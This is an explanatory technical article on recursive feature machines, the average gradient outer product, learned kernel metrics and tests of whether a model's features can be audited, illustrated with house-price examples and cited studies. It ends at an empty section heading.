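# Separating feature learning from prediction to make models easier to inspect: recursive feature machines, learned kernel metrics and concept bottlenecks

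## What does it mean to separate features from prediction, and why might it make a model easier to inspect?

Feature learning is how a machine learning model identifies the properties of its input that matter for a task. Prediction turns those properties into an answer. Most neural networks learn both at once, from the same examples and the same measure of error. This makes them hard to inspect, because training has no point at which a person could check the features before the rest of the model builds on them. Several families of methods separate the two. Recursive feature machines alternate between fitting a predictor and re-estimating its features. Other kernel methods learn a measure of distance between inputs, and concept bottleneck models predict through concepts that people have named.

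Suppose a model estimates the price of a house from its floor area, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms and location. These facts are the input. A feature is a quantity that the model computes from the input and uses to estimate the price. It may be one of these facts or a combination of them, such as bathrooms per bedroom. The representation is the full list of feature values for one house, and the predictor is the part of the model that maps this list to a price.

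A missing feature can cause visible errors in a model's predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) fitted a linear model to apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. The model explained 82% of the variance in price and added $350,000 for every bathroom. It had no feature for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms too high.

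### Training the two together or apart

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which computes new quantities from the ones below. To train a network to predict house prices, a program compares the network's prediction for a house with the actual sale price. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight (an adjustable number) contributed to the error, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. The earlier layers compute the features and the last layer uses them to predict the price, so each training step changes both the features and the predictor.

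Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, point to one inefficiency in learning features and the predictor together. Early in training, the network selects features using a half-trained predictor, and those features can be uninformative. Inspection is difficult for a different reason. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the standard objective rewards only prediction and does not require internal quantities that a person would recognize.

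An alternating method, such as a recursive feature machine, learns the features and the predictor in separate steps. It fits a predictor while the features stay fixed, re-estimates the features from the fitted predictor, and then fits the predictor again. Between fits, the features are stored separately from the predictor, so a person can print them out and look at them.

Staged methods learn the features first, freeze them, and then fit a predictor on top. This practice is common well outside interpretability research. *MJEPA* (2026), which describes a system for learning from sound and video, evaluates its encoder (the network that computes the features) by freezing it and training a light predictor on its output. It notes that deployed systems often freeze their encoders too. To make debugging easier, *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) keeps a deep network's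 features and fits a linear predictor with few nonzero weights to them, so that a person has fewer terms to examine for each decision. Concept bottleneck models also allow staged training, in which the frozen features are named concepts.

In the weakest kind of separation, an analyst leaves a finished model unchanged and trains a probe, a small predictor that tries to detect some property from the model's internal activations. A successful probe on a house-price network might show that its activations encode whether a house has a garden, but not that the predicted price depends on the garden. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that probes detect information a model never uses, and that they can score well even on randomized representations. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a method as built-in, rather than added afterwards,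 only if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

### Kernel regression and learned metrics

Kernel machines show the separation in its simplest mathematical form. A kernel machine prices a new house by comparing it with every house in the training data. The comparison uses a kernel, a function $K(x,z)$ that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Laplace kernel,

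$$K(x,z)=\exp(-\gamma\,\lVert x-z\rVert),$$

which equals 1 for identical houses and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls. The predicted price is a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training houses:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

It remains to find the coefficients $\alpha_i$. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function that minimizes the squared error on the training prices plus a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on the size of the function. The solution has a closed form,

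$$\alpha=\bigl(K(X,X)+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}y,$$

where $K(X,X)$ is the $n\times n$ table of similarities among the training houses, $I$ is the identity matrix and $y$ is the list of their prices. With $\lambda=0$ the fitted function passes through every training price, provided the table has an inverse. Larger values of $\lambda$ give a smoother function that tolerates some error.

Suppose the training data are two houses that sold for $400,000 and $600,000, and their similarity is 0.5. Relative to the average of $500,000, the prices are −100 and +100 (in thousands), and with $\lambda=0$ the formula gives coefficients of −200 and +200. For a new house with similarity 0.8 to the cheaper house and 0.625 to the more expensive one, the prediction is −200 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.625 = −35 relative to the average, or $465,000. Fitting the predictor means solving one system of linear equations. Radhakrishnan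 and colleagues say that solving it directly is practical up to about 100,000 training examples, and they use an approximate solver beyond that.

An ordinary kernel machine learns no features. It amounts to linear regression after a fixed transformation of the data, and the person who picks the kernel fixes that transformation in advance. If the table has a useless column, differences in that column count towards the distance as much as differences in location do. A learned metric removes this defect. It replaces the ordinary distance with

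$$\lVert x-z\rVert_M=\sqrt{(x-z)^{\top}M\,(x-z)},$$

where $M$ is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per input variable, restricted so that no squared distance is negative. Setting $M=I$ gives back the ordinary distance.

Suppose $M$ has 4 on its diagonal for longitude, 0.01 for days on the market, and zeros elsewhere. Two houses one unit apart in longitude are then at distance 2, while two houses one unit apart in days on the market are at distance 0.1. With $\gamma=1$ their similarities are 0.14 and 0.90, so the second pair counts as nearly identical. Entries off the diagonal make the distance depend on combinations of inputs. If the block for bathrooms and bedrooms has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, those two inputs affect the distance only through their difference, which is close to the feature that the New York model lacked.

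Using $M$ has the same effect as multiplying every input by the square root of $M$ and then measuring ordinary distance. The features are therefore stored in $M$ and the predictor in $\alpha$, so a person can examine one without the other. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) fitted a recursive feature machine to California house prices and found that longitude had the largest diagonal entry in the learned feature matrix. They connect this with the beaches and big cities on the state's western side, an explanation that comes from knowledge of California and not from the matrix.

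### Four tests of whether a representation is auditable

Separating the stages is meant to let an auditor inspect the features on their own, object to one and have the predictor refitted without it. But a separate stage can still be unreadable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that even linear models, which many people consider inherently transparent, lose decomposability when their inputs are heavily engineered features. Decomposability means that each part of a model has a meaning of its own. A learned metric can also be hard to inspect because of its size. For a color image of 96 by 96 pixels, which has 27,648 input values, the matrix $M$ has about 764 million entries.

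Calling a representation auditable therefore has to mean more than that it exists as a separate object. Four tests give the word content:

1. **Reading.** A person can tell what the parts of the representation stand for.
2. **Rebuilding.** The representation alone is enough to recover the model's prediction.
3. **Grounding.** The representation responds to the evidence a person would use.
4. **Intervention.** Changing the representation changes the output in the way its meaning implies.

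People who can read a model can still miss its mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in all, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. But when the model overestimated the price of an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, people who could see the coefficients corrected the error less than people who could not. The difference essentially disappeared when a note on the screen flagged the apartment as unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted them. These were laypeople estimating prices, and a trained auditor looking for faults may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat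 legibility as the goal.

For the rebuilding test, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, supply a measure. They score a set of concepts by

$$\eta=\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy attainable when the rest of the model receives only what the concept scores contain, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the full model, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is that of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts lose nothing. The measure can be unforgiving: if the label depends on whether an odd number of coins came up heads, knowing every coin but one earns a score of 0. Yeh and colleagues also note that a set of concepts can score very high and make no sense to people.

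Being able to rebuild a model's predictions from a feature also doesn't show that the model uses that feature. For example, a California price model might use distance from the coast and ignore longitude. The two are closely related, so an analyst could still recover many of the model's prices from longitude. Descriptions in words have a similar weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a sentence about a model's internal state can be enough to reconstruct that state and still be false.

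Grounding can fail even in a model that performs well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to judge from photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick, and it was right on 90.79% of test images. When they plotted which pixels its features used, the eyes stood out. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one individual lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. An auditor who checked only the label "lipstick" and the accuracy would not have discovered that the network relied more on the eyes than the lips.

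The intervention test is the most direct way to check whether the prediction depends on what a person reads. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies it to language models that write an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric for a student's answer, before giving a decision. In these tasks, a fixed rule, such as adding up the rubric's item scores, determines the decision, so every edit to the rubric has exactly one correct effect. The experimenters correct a faulty rubric or alter a sound one, then check whether the model's decision changes accordingly.

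Madsen and colleagues express the same idea numerically, requiring the change in output implied by the explanation to match the observed change within a set tolerance. For the test to be valid, the model must also have been trained on edits of this kind. Otherwise the experiment measures how the model behaves in states that never arose in training. Their other conditions cover whether the explained quantities are used in the computation, whether the human descriptions are accurate, and how much of the prediction the explained part accounts for.

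The tests can also conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a faithful account of a computation can be too large to understand, and that a small account with labels written by hand can be easy to understand but incomplete.

### What counts as a performance cost

Builders of an inspectable model may have to accept lower accuracy, or use more data or computation, than they would with the best comparable model without that constraint. Researchers disagree about whether inspectable models are usually less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports evidence on both sides. On 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, opaque combinations of models were more accurate than single decision trees and decision lists, though the difference was limited. Research on public-policy applications found no direct trade-off.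 *Transparent AI* (2025) attributes much of the difference to the domain, with small gaps where the underlying relationships are simple and potentially larger ones for high-dimensional data.

Making a model interpretable can require more computation even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data and found an "interpretability tax" in the form of longer training times for methods that search explicitly for sparse structure. They compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results don't show how far the whole group trails opaque models.

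Freezing features can reduce accuracy even when people don't need to be able to read them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Freeze the Encoder?*, measured this effect on Brightkite, a social network built around location check-ins. An encoder summarized each user's check-ins, and a second network combined the summaries with known friendships to predict others. Two versions started from the same pretrained encoder, but one kept it frozen while the other kept adjusting it during training on the friendship task. The score, mean reciprocal rank, reaches 100 when the model always ranks the true friend above 100 random strangers. The frozen version scored 76.8 and the adjusted one 87.4, though the adjusted version took 2.2 times as long to train per epoch (one pass through the data) and used 1.9 times the peak memory. Freezing the encoder therefore lowered the score by 10.6 points without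 making the summaries any easier to read.

The accuracy lost by freezing the encoder varies by task. When Chen and colleagues tested models for detecting fraudulent reviewers, where most of the useful information is in the review text, the best jointly trained models outperformed the best frozen ones by roughly 2 to 6 points on a different accuracy measure. One practical benefit of freezing is that a company can train an encoder once on plentiful unlabeled data and reuse it for many tasks.

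Learning features first and fine-tuning them for prediction later can be more accurate than learning both jointly, if the feature task is good enough. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches for image classification. On a set of crisis images with all labels available, joint training was more accurate when the feature task was restoring color (72.9% against 66.3%) or detecting rotation (75.1% against 71.7%). Learning the features first was more accurate with SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture (79.4% against 74.1%).

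The definition of useful capability depends on the kind of data. For tables, it usually means low error on rows held back from training, and the comparison is often with gradient-boosted decision trees, the standard tool for such data. Tables also make the reading test easier to pass, because their columns already have names. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so an image classifier has to build features before anyone can name them, and the natural comparison is with a network that has no constraints on its features.

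Language models have no single task to score, so researchers measure how well they predict text and average their results over many benchmarks. How good a model looks depends heavily on which models it is compared with. Madsen and colleagues compare their interpretable 8-billion-parameter model with open models of similar size, which are much easier to match than the strongest commercial systems.

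## How does a recursive feature machine alternate between the two?

A learned metric needs a rule for choosing the matrix $M$. A recursive feature machine (RFM) derives $M$ from its own predictor, stretching distances along the inputs that affect the predictions most. Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the algorithm in their 2022 preprint, and *Science* published a later version in 2024. The steps are:

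1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that every input counts equally.
2. Fit kernel regression, using $M$ to measure distance.
3. Compute the gradient of the fitted predictor at each training point.
4. Average the outer products of these gradients to get the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
5. Replace $M$ with the AGOP or a power of it.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a few rounds, then keep the round with the lowest error on validation data (examples held back from fitting).

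"Equally" in step 1 depends on the units of the inputs, because a slope per mile differs from a slope per kilometer. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore rescale each column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one before fitting xRFM, their version of the algorithm for tabular data.

### Fitting the predictor and finding its slopes

In each round, the learned metric takes the place of ordinary distance in the Laplace kernel:

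$$K_M(x,z)=\exp\bigl(-\gamma\,\lVert x-z\rVert_M\bigr).$$

The formula for the coefficients stays the same, with $K_M$ in place of $K$:

$$\alpha=\bigl(K_M(X,X)+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}y.$$

Other kernels work too. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) defines $K_M(x,z)=K(\sqrt{M}x,\sqrt{M}z)$ for any base kernel $K$. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) uses, among others, a quadratic kernel, $(x^{\top}Mz)^2$, where $M$ reweights products of inputs instead of distances.

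The gradient $\nabla\hat f(x)$ is the list of slopes of the prediction at $x$, one for each input. For the Laplace kernel, differentiating the weighted sum of similarities gives the gradient at training point $x_j$:

$$\nabla \hat f(x_j)=-\gamma\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_i\,K_M(x_j,x_i)\,\frac{M(x_j-x_i)}{\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert_M}.$$

Beaglehole and colleagues leave the $i=j$ term out of the sum because the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at distance zero, where its slope is undefined. Suppose the two houses from the previous section, with coefficients of −200 and +200, differ in only one input and $\gamma=1$, so that a similarity of 0.5 puts them 0.69 apart. At the cheaper house, the slope of the fitted price jumps from −100 on one side to 300 on the other (in thousands of dollars per unit). Dropping the house's own term gives a slope of 100, the average of the two.

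### The average gradient outer product

The outer product of a gradient with itself is a table of the products of every pair of slopes. The AGOP averages these tables over the training points:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\hat f(x_i)\,\nabla\hat f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the average squared slope of the prediction along one input. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the slopes along two different inputs. It is positive when the prediction tends to rise with both inputs or fall with both, and negative when the prediction tends to rise with one and fall with the other.

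Suppose the first fit is $\hat f(x)=x_1^2+0.3x_2$, and the four training points have $x_1=-2,-1,1,2$. The gradient is $(2x_1,\,0.3)$, so the values of $x_2$ don't matter. At $x_1=-2$ and $x_1=2$ the outer products are

$$\begin{pmatrix}16&-1.2\\-1.2&0.09\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}16&1.2\\1.2&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

The points at −1 and 1 give diagonal entries of 4 and 0.09, with −0.6 and 0.6 off the diagonal. Averaging all four gives

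$$G=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average gradient, by contrast, is $(0,\,0.3)$, because the slopes along $x_1$ are −4, −2, 2 and 4, which cancel. A method that ranked inputs by average slope would discard $x_1$ and keep $x_2$, even though moving $x_1$ from 1 to 2 raises the prediction by 3 and the same step in $x_2$ raises it by only 0.3. Squaring before averaging prevents the cancellation but loses the sign, so the function $-x_1^2+0.3x_2$ has the same AGOP.

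In some experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtract the average gradient from each gradient before they form the outer products, and on one set of tables they tune whether to do so. In the example, centering the gradients turns $(2x_1,0.3)$ into $(2x_1,0)$ and the AGOP into $\mathrm{diag}(10,0)$, which erases $x_2$. Any input with a constant slope would also have a zero on the diagonal.

The AGOP also covers combinations of inputs. For any direction $v$ of length 1,

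$$v^{\top}Gv=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(v\cdot\nabla\hat f(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

which is the average squared slope of the prediction along $v$. The eigenvectors of $G$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector. The top eigenvector is the direction in which predictions change most. If a price model depends only on the number of bathrooms minus the number of bedrooms, with slope 1, every gradient is $(1,-1)$ and

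$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction "one more bathroom, one fewer bedroom" has eigenvalue 2. The direction "one more of each" has eigenvalue 0 because it leaves the price unchanged. Beaglehole and colleagues compare the method to a supervised form of principal component analysis. The AGOP finds directions in which the prediction varies, rather than the inputs as in ordinary principal component analysis.

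For a model with several outputs, such as a score for each class, the gradient becomes a table with one row per output. The AGOP combines the squared slopes of all the outputs, so it doesn't record which output depends on which input.

### From the AGOP to new distances

The original algorithm sets $M=G$. In the example, this makes a step in $x_1$ count about ten times as much as an equal step in $x_2$. Many later versions use the square root of $G$, which reduces this difference. The table gives the distance under $M$ between two points one unit apart, and their similarity with $\gamma=1$.

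| Metric $M$ | Distance, one unit in $x_1$ | Distance, one unit in $x_2$ | Similarity, $x_1$ | Similarity, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| $G=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.09)$ | 3.16 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| $G^{1/2}=\mathrm{diag}(3.16,\,0.30)$ | 1.78 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

With $M=G$, two training points that differ only in $x_2$ have similar influence on a new prediction, while a training point one unit away from the new input in $x_1$ contributes very little. The predictor can therefore combine data from points with different values of $x_2$ and fit finer changes in $x_1$.

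Raising a matrix to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. For a diagonal matrix, this raises each diagonal entry to the power, but in general it doesn't work entry by entry. The square root of the bathroom and bedroom matrix is 0.71 times the original, because its only nonzero eigenvalue falls from 2 to 1.41. A power below 1 narrows the gap between strong and weak directions. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives 1/2 as the common choice, and Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues use it in all their experiments in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024).

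Published powers are easy to misread because authors use $M$ in two ways. In the original algorithm, $M$ is the metric. In the main text of the xRFM paper, $M$ multiplies the inputs directly. Since

$$\lVert Mx-Mz\rVert^2=(x-z)^{\top}M^2(x-z)\quad\text{for symmetric }M,$$

the metric is then $M^2$, and a power of $c$ on the AGOP has the effect of a power of $2c$ in the original convention.

| Version | Role of $M$ | Update | Resulting metric |
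|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | metric | $M=G$ | $G$ |
| Mallinar and colleagues | metric | $M=G^{1/2}$ | $G^{1/2}$ |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, main text | multiplies inputs | $M=G^{c}$, with $c$ typically 1/4 or 1/2 | $G^{1/2}$ or $G$ |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, pseudocode | metric | $M=G$ divided by its largest entry | rescaled $G$ |

The same model can therefore have two different matrices. Under the original convention, the matrix in the example contains 10 and 0.09, a ratio of 111 to 1. If $M$ multiplies the inputs instead, it contains 3.16 and 0.3, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Comparing the importance of inputs across two implementations requires checking which convention each one follows. Dividing $M$ by its largest entry, as the xRFM pseudocode does, doesn't change these ratios. It changes only the overall scale of distance, which the kernel's $\gamma$ also controls.

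The effect of the power is clearest when the predictor is linear. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) characterizes the fixed points of the alternation in that case. In sparse linear regression, among coefficients that fit the training data exactly, the metric $G^{1/2}$ leads to critical points of the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the metric $G$ leads to critical points of the sum of their logarithms. A logarithm falls without limit as a coefficient approaches zero, so removing a small coefficient lowers the second sum far more than trimming a large one. Higher powers strengthen the bias towards models that rely on few directions.

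### Repeating the rounds

Every round computes gradients with respect to the original inputs, even though the predictor uses stretched distances. To see why, suppose that the second round, with $M=G$, fits the same function as the first. Its slopes along $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unchanged, so the AGOP is again $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.09)$ and $M$ does not change. But in the stretched coordinates $z_1=3.16x_1$ and $z_2=0.3x_2$, the function is $z_1^2/10+z_2$, and its AGOP is the identity matrix. Setting $M$ to the identity would discard the weighting learned in the first round.

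In practice the second fit differs from the first because the distances have changed. The gradient formula contains $M$ as a factor, so a direction with a small weight tends to produce small slopes, which give it a small weight in the next round. A direction with a weight of exactly zero stays at zero. If centering erases $x_2$ in the first round, no later predictor depends on $x_2$, regardless of the data. In their linear analysis, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy add a small constant to each eigenvalue so that no direction has a weight of zero, though leaving it out made no difference in their experiments on filling in missing matrix entries.

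The first fit treats all inputs alike and may predict badly, but it can still help identify which inputs matter. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that, under certain conditions, the AGOP of a single kernel fit identifies the relevant directions while the fit's prediction error is still large.

Training error can't show when to stop, because with $\lambda=0$ the predictor typically fits the training data exactly in every round, even if its features are poor. In an extreme case from Mallinar and colleagues, an RFM learns arithmetic modulo 61 (addition, for example, that wraps around to 0 after 60). Training error was zero from the start, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The feature matrix had been moving steadily towards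 a striped pattern suited to the task the whole time. A flat validation score over a few rounds is therefore weak evidence that the features have stopped improving.

On tabular data, recursive feature machines usually run for only a few rounds. Radhakrishnan and colleagues search over five, and Beaglehole and colleagues typically run no more than ten. The xRFM pseudocode returns the coefficients from the best round and the matrix that the predictor used in that round, which was computed from the previous round's gradients. The predictor uses this matrix for every prediction, but it isn't the returned predictor's own AGOP, and computing that would take one more step. If the first round is the best, the returned matrix is the identity and the model has learned no features.

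### The cost of a round and the absence of backpropagation

The amount of computation in one round depends on the number of training points $n$ and the number of inputs $d$. The table gives approximate operation counts, ignoring constant factors, for a medium-sized tabular dataset and for 20,000 color images of 96 by 96 pixels.

| Step | Growth | $n=10{,}000$, $d=100$ | $n=20{,}000$, $d=27{,}648$ |
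|---|---|---|---|
| Compute all similarities | $n^2d$ | 10 billion | 11 trillion |
| Solve for the coefficients | $n^3$ | 1 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Compute all gradients | $n^2d$ | 10 billion | 11 trillion |
| Average the outer products | $nd^2$ | 100 million | 15 trillion |
| Take a power of the matrix | $d^3$ | 1 million | 21 trillion |

On tabular data, the linear solve takes nearly all the time in each round. On images, learning the feature matrix takes as much computation as fitting the predictor. Memory is also a limit because the similarities fill a table of $n^2$ numbers. Beaglehole and colleagues report that direct solvers need more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory beyond about 70,000 points.

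Several shortcuts reduce the time and memory needed. For photographs of faces, Radhakrishnan and colleagues average the gradients of at most 20,000 points and run a single round. For very large datasets, they use an approximate solver, EigenPro, which improves the coefficients step by step and stops early. Keeping only the diagonal of the AGOP reduces the feature matrix from $d^2$ numbers to $d$ and makes its powers trivial to compute, but it discards information about combinations of inputs. For example, the diagonal of the bathroom and bedroom matrix is the identity, so the metric no longer reflects that only the difference between the two inputs matters.

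None of these steps uses backpropagation, the backward pass that trains a neural network. The title of the *Science* version, as quoted in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?*, refers to "backpropagation-free machine learning models". An RFM has only one layer of coefficients, and a linear solve finds them directly. The gradients it computes are slopes of the prediction with respect to the inputs. Training a neural network instead requires slopes of the error with respect to the weights, and a learning rate that sets how far to move each weight. The AGOP formula gives an RFM's new matrix directly, so there is no learning rate to choose.

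The labels affect $M$ only through the fitted predictor. If the predictor learns a misleading pattern from the training data, the AGOP records that pattern as important, and the next round stretches distances along it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw this when they repeated their lipstick experiment with an RFM. Replacing the eyes in the test photographs lowered its accuracy by 39.06%, compared with 6.02% for the lips.

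### How xRFM adds a tree

A single feature matrix applies the same metric to all the data, so it works poorly when different inputs matter for different groups. Solving one linear system for the whole dataset also becomes impractical as the dataset grows. xRFM addresses both problems by splitting the data with a binary tree and fitting a separate RFM in each final group, or leaf.

To split a group, xRFM draws a random sample from it, runs one round of an RFM on the sample and takes the top eigenvector $v$ of the AGOP. It then computes $v\cdot x$ for every point in the group and divides the group at the median. It repeats this until no group exceeds a maximum size, typically 60,000 points. Each final group, or leaf, gets its own RFM with its own coefficients, feature matrix and settings, which xRFM tunes on the validation points that fall into that leaf. To predict for a new point, xRFM follows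 the splits down to one leaf and uses that leaf's RFM.

Splitting at the median keeps the groups equal in size. For example, a dataset of 500,000 points needs four levels of splits, which produce 16 leaves of 31,250 points each. The number of operations in a direct solve grows with the cube of the number of points, so 16 small solves take about 1/256 of the operations of one large solve. With a fixed maximum leaf size, the total time to fit the leaves grows in proportion to $n$, and the splitting raises training time to the order of $n\log n$.

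Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the benefit for features with an artificial function of independent, normally distributed inputs:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}|x_0|\,(x_1+x_3+x_5)&\text{if }x_0>0,\\-|x_0|\,(x_9+x_{11}+x_{13})&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary RFM identifies all seven inputs as relevant, without showing that three of them matter only when $x_0$ is positive and three others only when it isn't. xRFM splits on $x_0$ first, and each leaf then learns its own set of relevant inputs. The AGOP of the true function explains this split, since the average squared slope is 3 along $x_0$ and 1.5 along each of the next strongest directions, the two sums of three inputs. The example is favorable because the function changes at $x_0=0$, which is the median. If it changed at $x_0=1$, the upper half would still mix both cases.

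The AGOP may not be the best way to choose splits. Beaglehole and colleagues compared three ways of splitting on seven large regression datasets, averaging the errors in a way that limits the influence of any single dataset. The average error was 0.344 for AGOP splits, 0.350 for splits along the direction of greatest variation in the inputs, and 0.341 for splits on a single column chosen by a random-forest criterion. On twelve classification datasets, all three were within 0.0003 of each other. A split on one named column is also easier to read than a split on a weighted combination of every column, so these results suggest an auditor could ask for single-column splits with little or no loss of accuracy.

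These comparisons used an optional refinement that blends the predictions of up to eight leaves. A leaf gets more weight when the point lies more clearly on its side of each split. Blending reduced the error of AGOP splits on the regression datasets only from 0.3446 to 0.3440, and it raised the average evaluation time from 77 to 187 seconds. It also makes predictions harder to trace, since up to eight feature matrices can contribute to each one.

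Within each leaf, xRFM also adapts the kernel to tables. The standard Laplace kernel depends only on ordinary distance, so rotating the data, which mixes the columns together, leaves the first fit unchanged. Columns such as age or income have separate meanings that a rotation destroys. xRFM therefore tries kernels of the form

$$K_{p,q}(x,z)=\exp\bigl(-\lVert x-z\rVert_p^{\,q}/L^q\bigr),\qquad 0<q\le p\le 2,$$

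where $\lVert x-z\rVert_p$ adds up the differences in each column after raising them to the power $p$, and then takes the $p$-th root. With $p=2$ this is ordinary distance. With $p$ below 2, distances depend on which columns the differences fall in, and a rotation changes them. The program also tries both the full AGOP and its diagonal, and validation error decides between them. An auditor may therefore receive a full matrix from one leaf and a list of column weights from another.

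## When does the alternation find the features that matter, and when does it fail?

A recursive feature machine works when its early fits, even inaccurate ones, respond to the inputs that determine the answer. Researchers check this on problems where they know those inputs in advance. The usual choice is a multi-index model, in which the target depends on the input only through a few directions:

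$$f^*(x)=h(Ux).$$

The matrix $U$ has $d$ columns, one per input variable, and $r$ rows, one per direction, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The function $h$ can be complicated, but its input is only $r$ numbers. If a house price depends only on bathrooms minus bedrooms, then $r=1$ and the single row of $U$ contains 0.71 for bathrooms, −0.71 for bedrooms and zeros elsewhere.

For such a target, finding the right features means finding the space spanned by the directions in $U$, which statisticians call the central subspace. The data can't identify individual directions within that space, because any function of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is also a function of $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. A sparse function is the special case in which each direction is one input variable.

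The AGOP of the true function would reveal the central subspace immediately. By the chain rule, it equals

$$U^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla h\,\nabla h^{\top}\bigr]\,U,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible inputs. The average squared slope is zero in every direction perpendicular to the central subspace and positive in every direction within it, unless $h$ is flat along that direction. But an RFM has only the AGOP of its own fitted predictor, which may be a poor copy of the truth.

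### Linear predictors

The theory is most complete when the predictor is linear. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in the analysis of linear models that PNAS published in 2025, show that the alternation then becomes iteratively reweighted least squares. This older statistical method repeats a least-squares fit and changes the penalty on each coefficient between fits. In sparse regression, where the feature matrix is diagonal, each round chooses the coefficients $z_j$ that fit the data exactly and minimize

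$$\sum_j \frac{z_j^2}{w_j}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is computed from the previous round's coefficient $z_j$ and equals $|z_j|$ if the metric is $G^{1/2}$ or $z_j^2$ if the metric is $G$. A small coefficient therefore gets a small weight, so the next round penalizes that coefficient more heavily.

Suppose the only observation is $2z_1+z_2=2$. All weights start at 1, and the coefficients develop as follows:

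| Round | $(z_1,z_2)$ with metric $G^{1/2}$ | $(z_1,z_2)$ with metric $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.40) | (0.80, 0.40) |
| 2 | (0.89, 0.22) | (0.94, 0.12) |
| 3 | (0.94, 0.12) | (0.996, 0.008) |

Both columns approach (1, 0), which fits the observation using only one input. The slope of the penalty, $2z_j/w_j$, explains why. Once the coefficients stop changing, $w_j=|z_j|$ makes this slope 2 or −2, the same as the slope of $2|z_j|$. The fixed point therefore satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the sum of absolute coefficients, even though each round solved only a least-squares problem. With $w_j=z_j^2$, the slope is $2/z_j$, the same as the slope of $2\log|z_j|$, which explains why higher powers of the AGOP favor sparser models.

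The same argument applies to low-rank matrices, which are tables in which every row is a combination of a few patterns. The task is to fill in missing entries, and the strengths of the patterns (the singular values) replace the coefficients. A 100 by 100 table built from five patterns has 975 degrees of freedom, so in principle about a tenth of its 10,000 entries could determine the rest. In simulations, the linear RFM with metric $G$ recovered such tables reliably from fewer observed entries than three-layer linear networks or the standard convex method needed, with savings of up to thousands of entries. For sparse regression, $G^{1/2}$ did better than $G$, so the best power of $G$ depends on the problem.

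These theorems describe where the alternation can settle, but they don't prove full recovery. For metrics between $G^{1/2}$ and $G$, earlier convergence proofs still apply. The method is conjectured to recover the true table from a random sample of entries without a small constant added to the eigenvalues. A sparse answer can also be wrong. In the example above, (0, 2) fits the observation with one input too. If (0, 2) were the true answer, the alternation would still approach (1, 0), because the first fit relied more on $z_1$. Correcting this error would require more observations.

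### How closely the matrix follows its infinite-data version

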